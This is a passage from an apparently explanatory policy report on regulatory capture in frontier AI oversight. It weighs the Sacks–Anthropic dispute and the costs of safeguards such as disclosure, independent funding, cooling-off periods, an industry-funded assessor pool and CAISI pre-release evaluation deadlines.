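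The charge of capture is much weaker. No federal law of the kind Sacks describes has passed, so policy has not shifted. He has conceded that Anthropic's motives may be ideological, but insists that its proposals are capture "regardless" because they create "moats" around big companies. Stigler likewise judged a rule by who gains from it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the industry must knowingly push policy away from the public interest, and a company that sincerely believes its proposal protects the public does not do that. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their worries, though this is one journalist's impression.

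Most of the dispute is about what the public interest requires. Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, even rules that impose little burden may not be justified, but some loss of competition would be acceptable if Amodei is right about the danger.

Other critics distrust Anthropic without sharing Sacks's dislike of regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens might also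 try to capture an AI regulator.

### What each safeguard does and what it costs

Publishing agreements and test results takes less effort than the other protections and makes them easier to check. If outsiders know that a company promised testers 30 days and a version without safeguards, they can see when it starts giving testers 10 days and less access. Attackers and competitors also read what is published, but an agency can handle most of this risk by withholding the details of a flaw until the company has fixed it, and by stating what it has left out.

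Independent funding stops a company from punishing its testers by withholding payment. Tax funding works well, but politicians can cut it. A compulsory fee on the industry is steadier, provided the company cannot reduce its fee after a bad report. Neither source of funding makes officials less dependent on the company for information.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep officials from going easy on companies in the hope of a better job. Federal ethics law already stops senior American officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but it does not generally stop them from taking the job. A stricter rule could bar testers from working for a company they had recently tested. The benefit may be modest, since the study of American bank supervisors did not find that lenient ones were hoping for jobs at the banks. The rule could also make hiring much harder, because the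 field has so few experts and some would refuse to join the government at all. Paying testers while they wait would help. If five testers left CAISI in a year and each received $200,000, it would cost $1 million, a tenth of the centre's reported budget.

When one body tests and another enforces, testers who have grown sympathetic to a company do not decide whether to punish it. In the game, this lets testers stay flexible while the threat of retaliation remains believable. But the law has to specify what testers must report, as it would have to for AISI. Two bodies also need more staff than one, and the company may have to answer the same questions twice.

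Third-party assessors avoid some of the problems of government testers, but the company being assessed usually chooses and pays them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review. Koivula and Tlaie compare the danger to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed.

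Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company could then no longer drop an assessor for being too critical. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. If the five companies with CAISI agreements each paid that much, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million, at least five times CAISI's reported budget of $10 million. They also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference.

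The fund's weak point is its management. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, start the fund and that an independent non-profit manage it, with advice from industry and civil society. Companies that joined voluntarily could threaten to leave, and together they might press for lenient assessors. A law could make the payments compulsory and let a public agency appoint the managers, which would protect the fund better from the companies but expose it more to political pressure.

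The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests this might be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors for about five companies. It examines a framework under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The deadline addresses Sacks's worry about queues, but it also means a company could escape a full evaluation without influencing any testers if Congress gave CAISI too few staff to finish on time.
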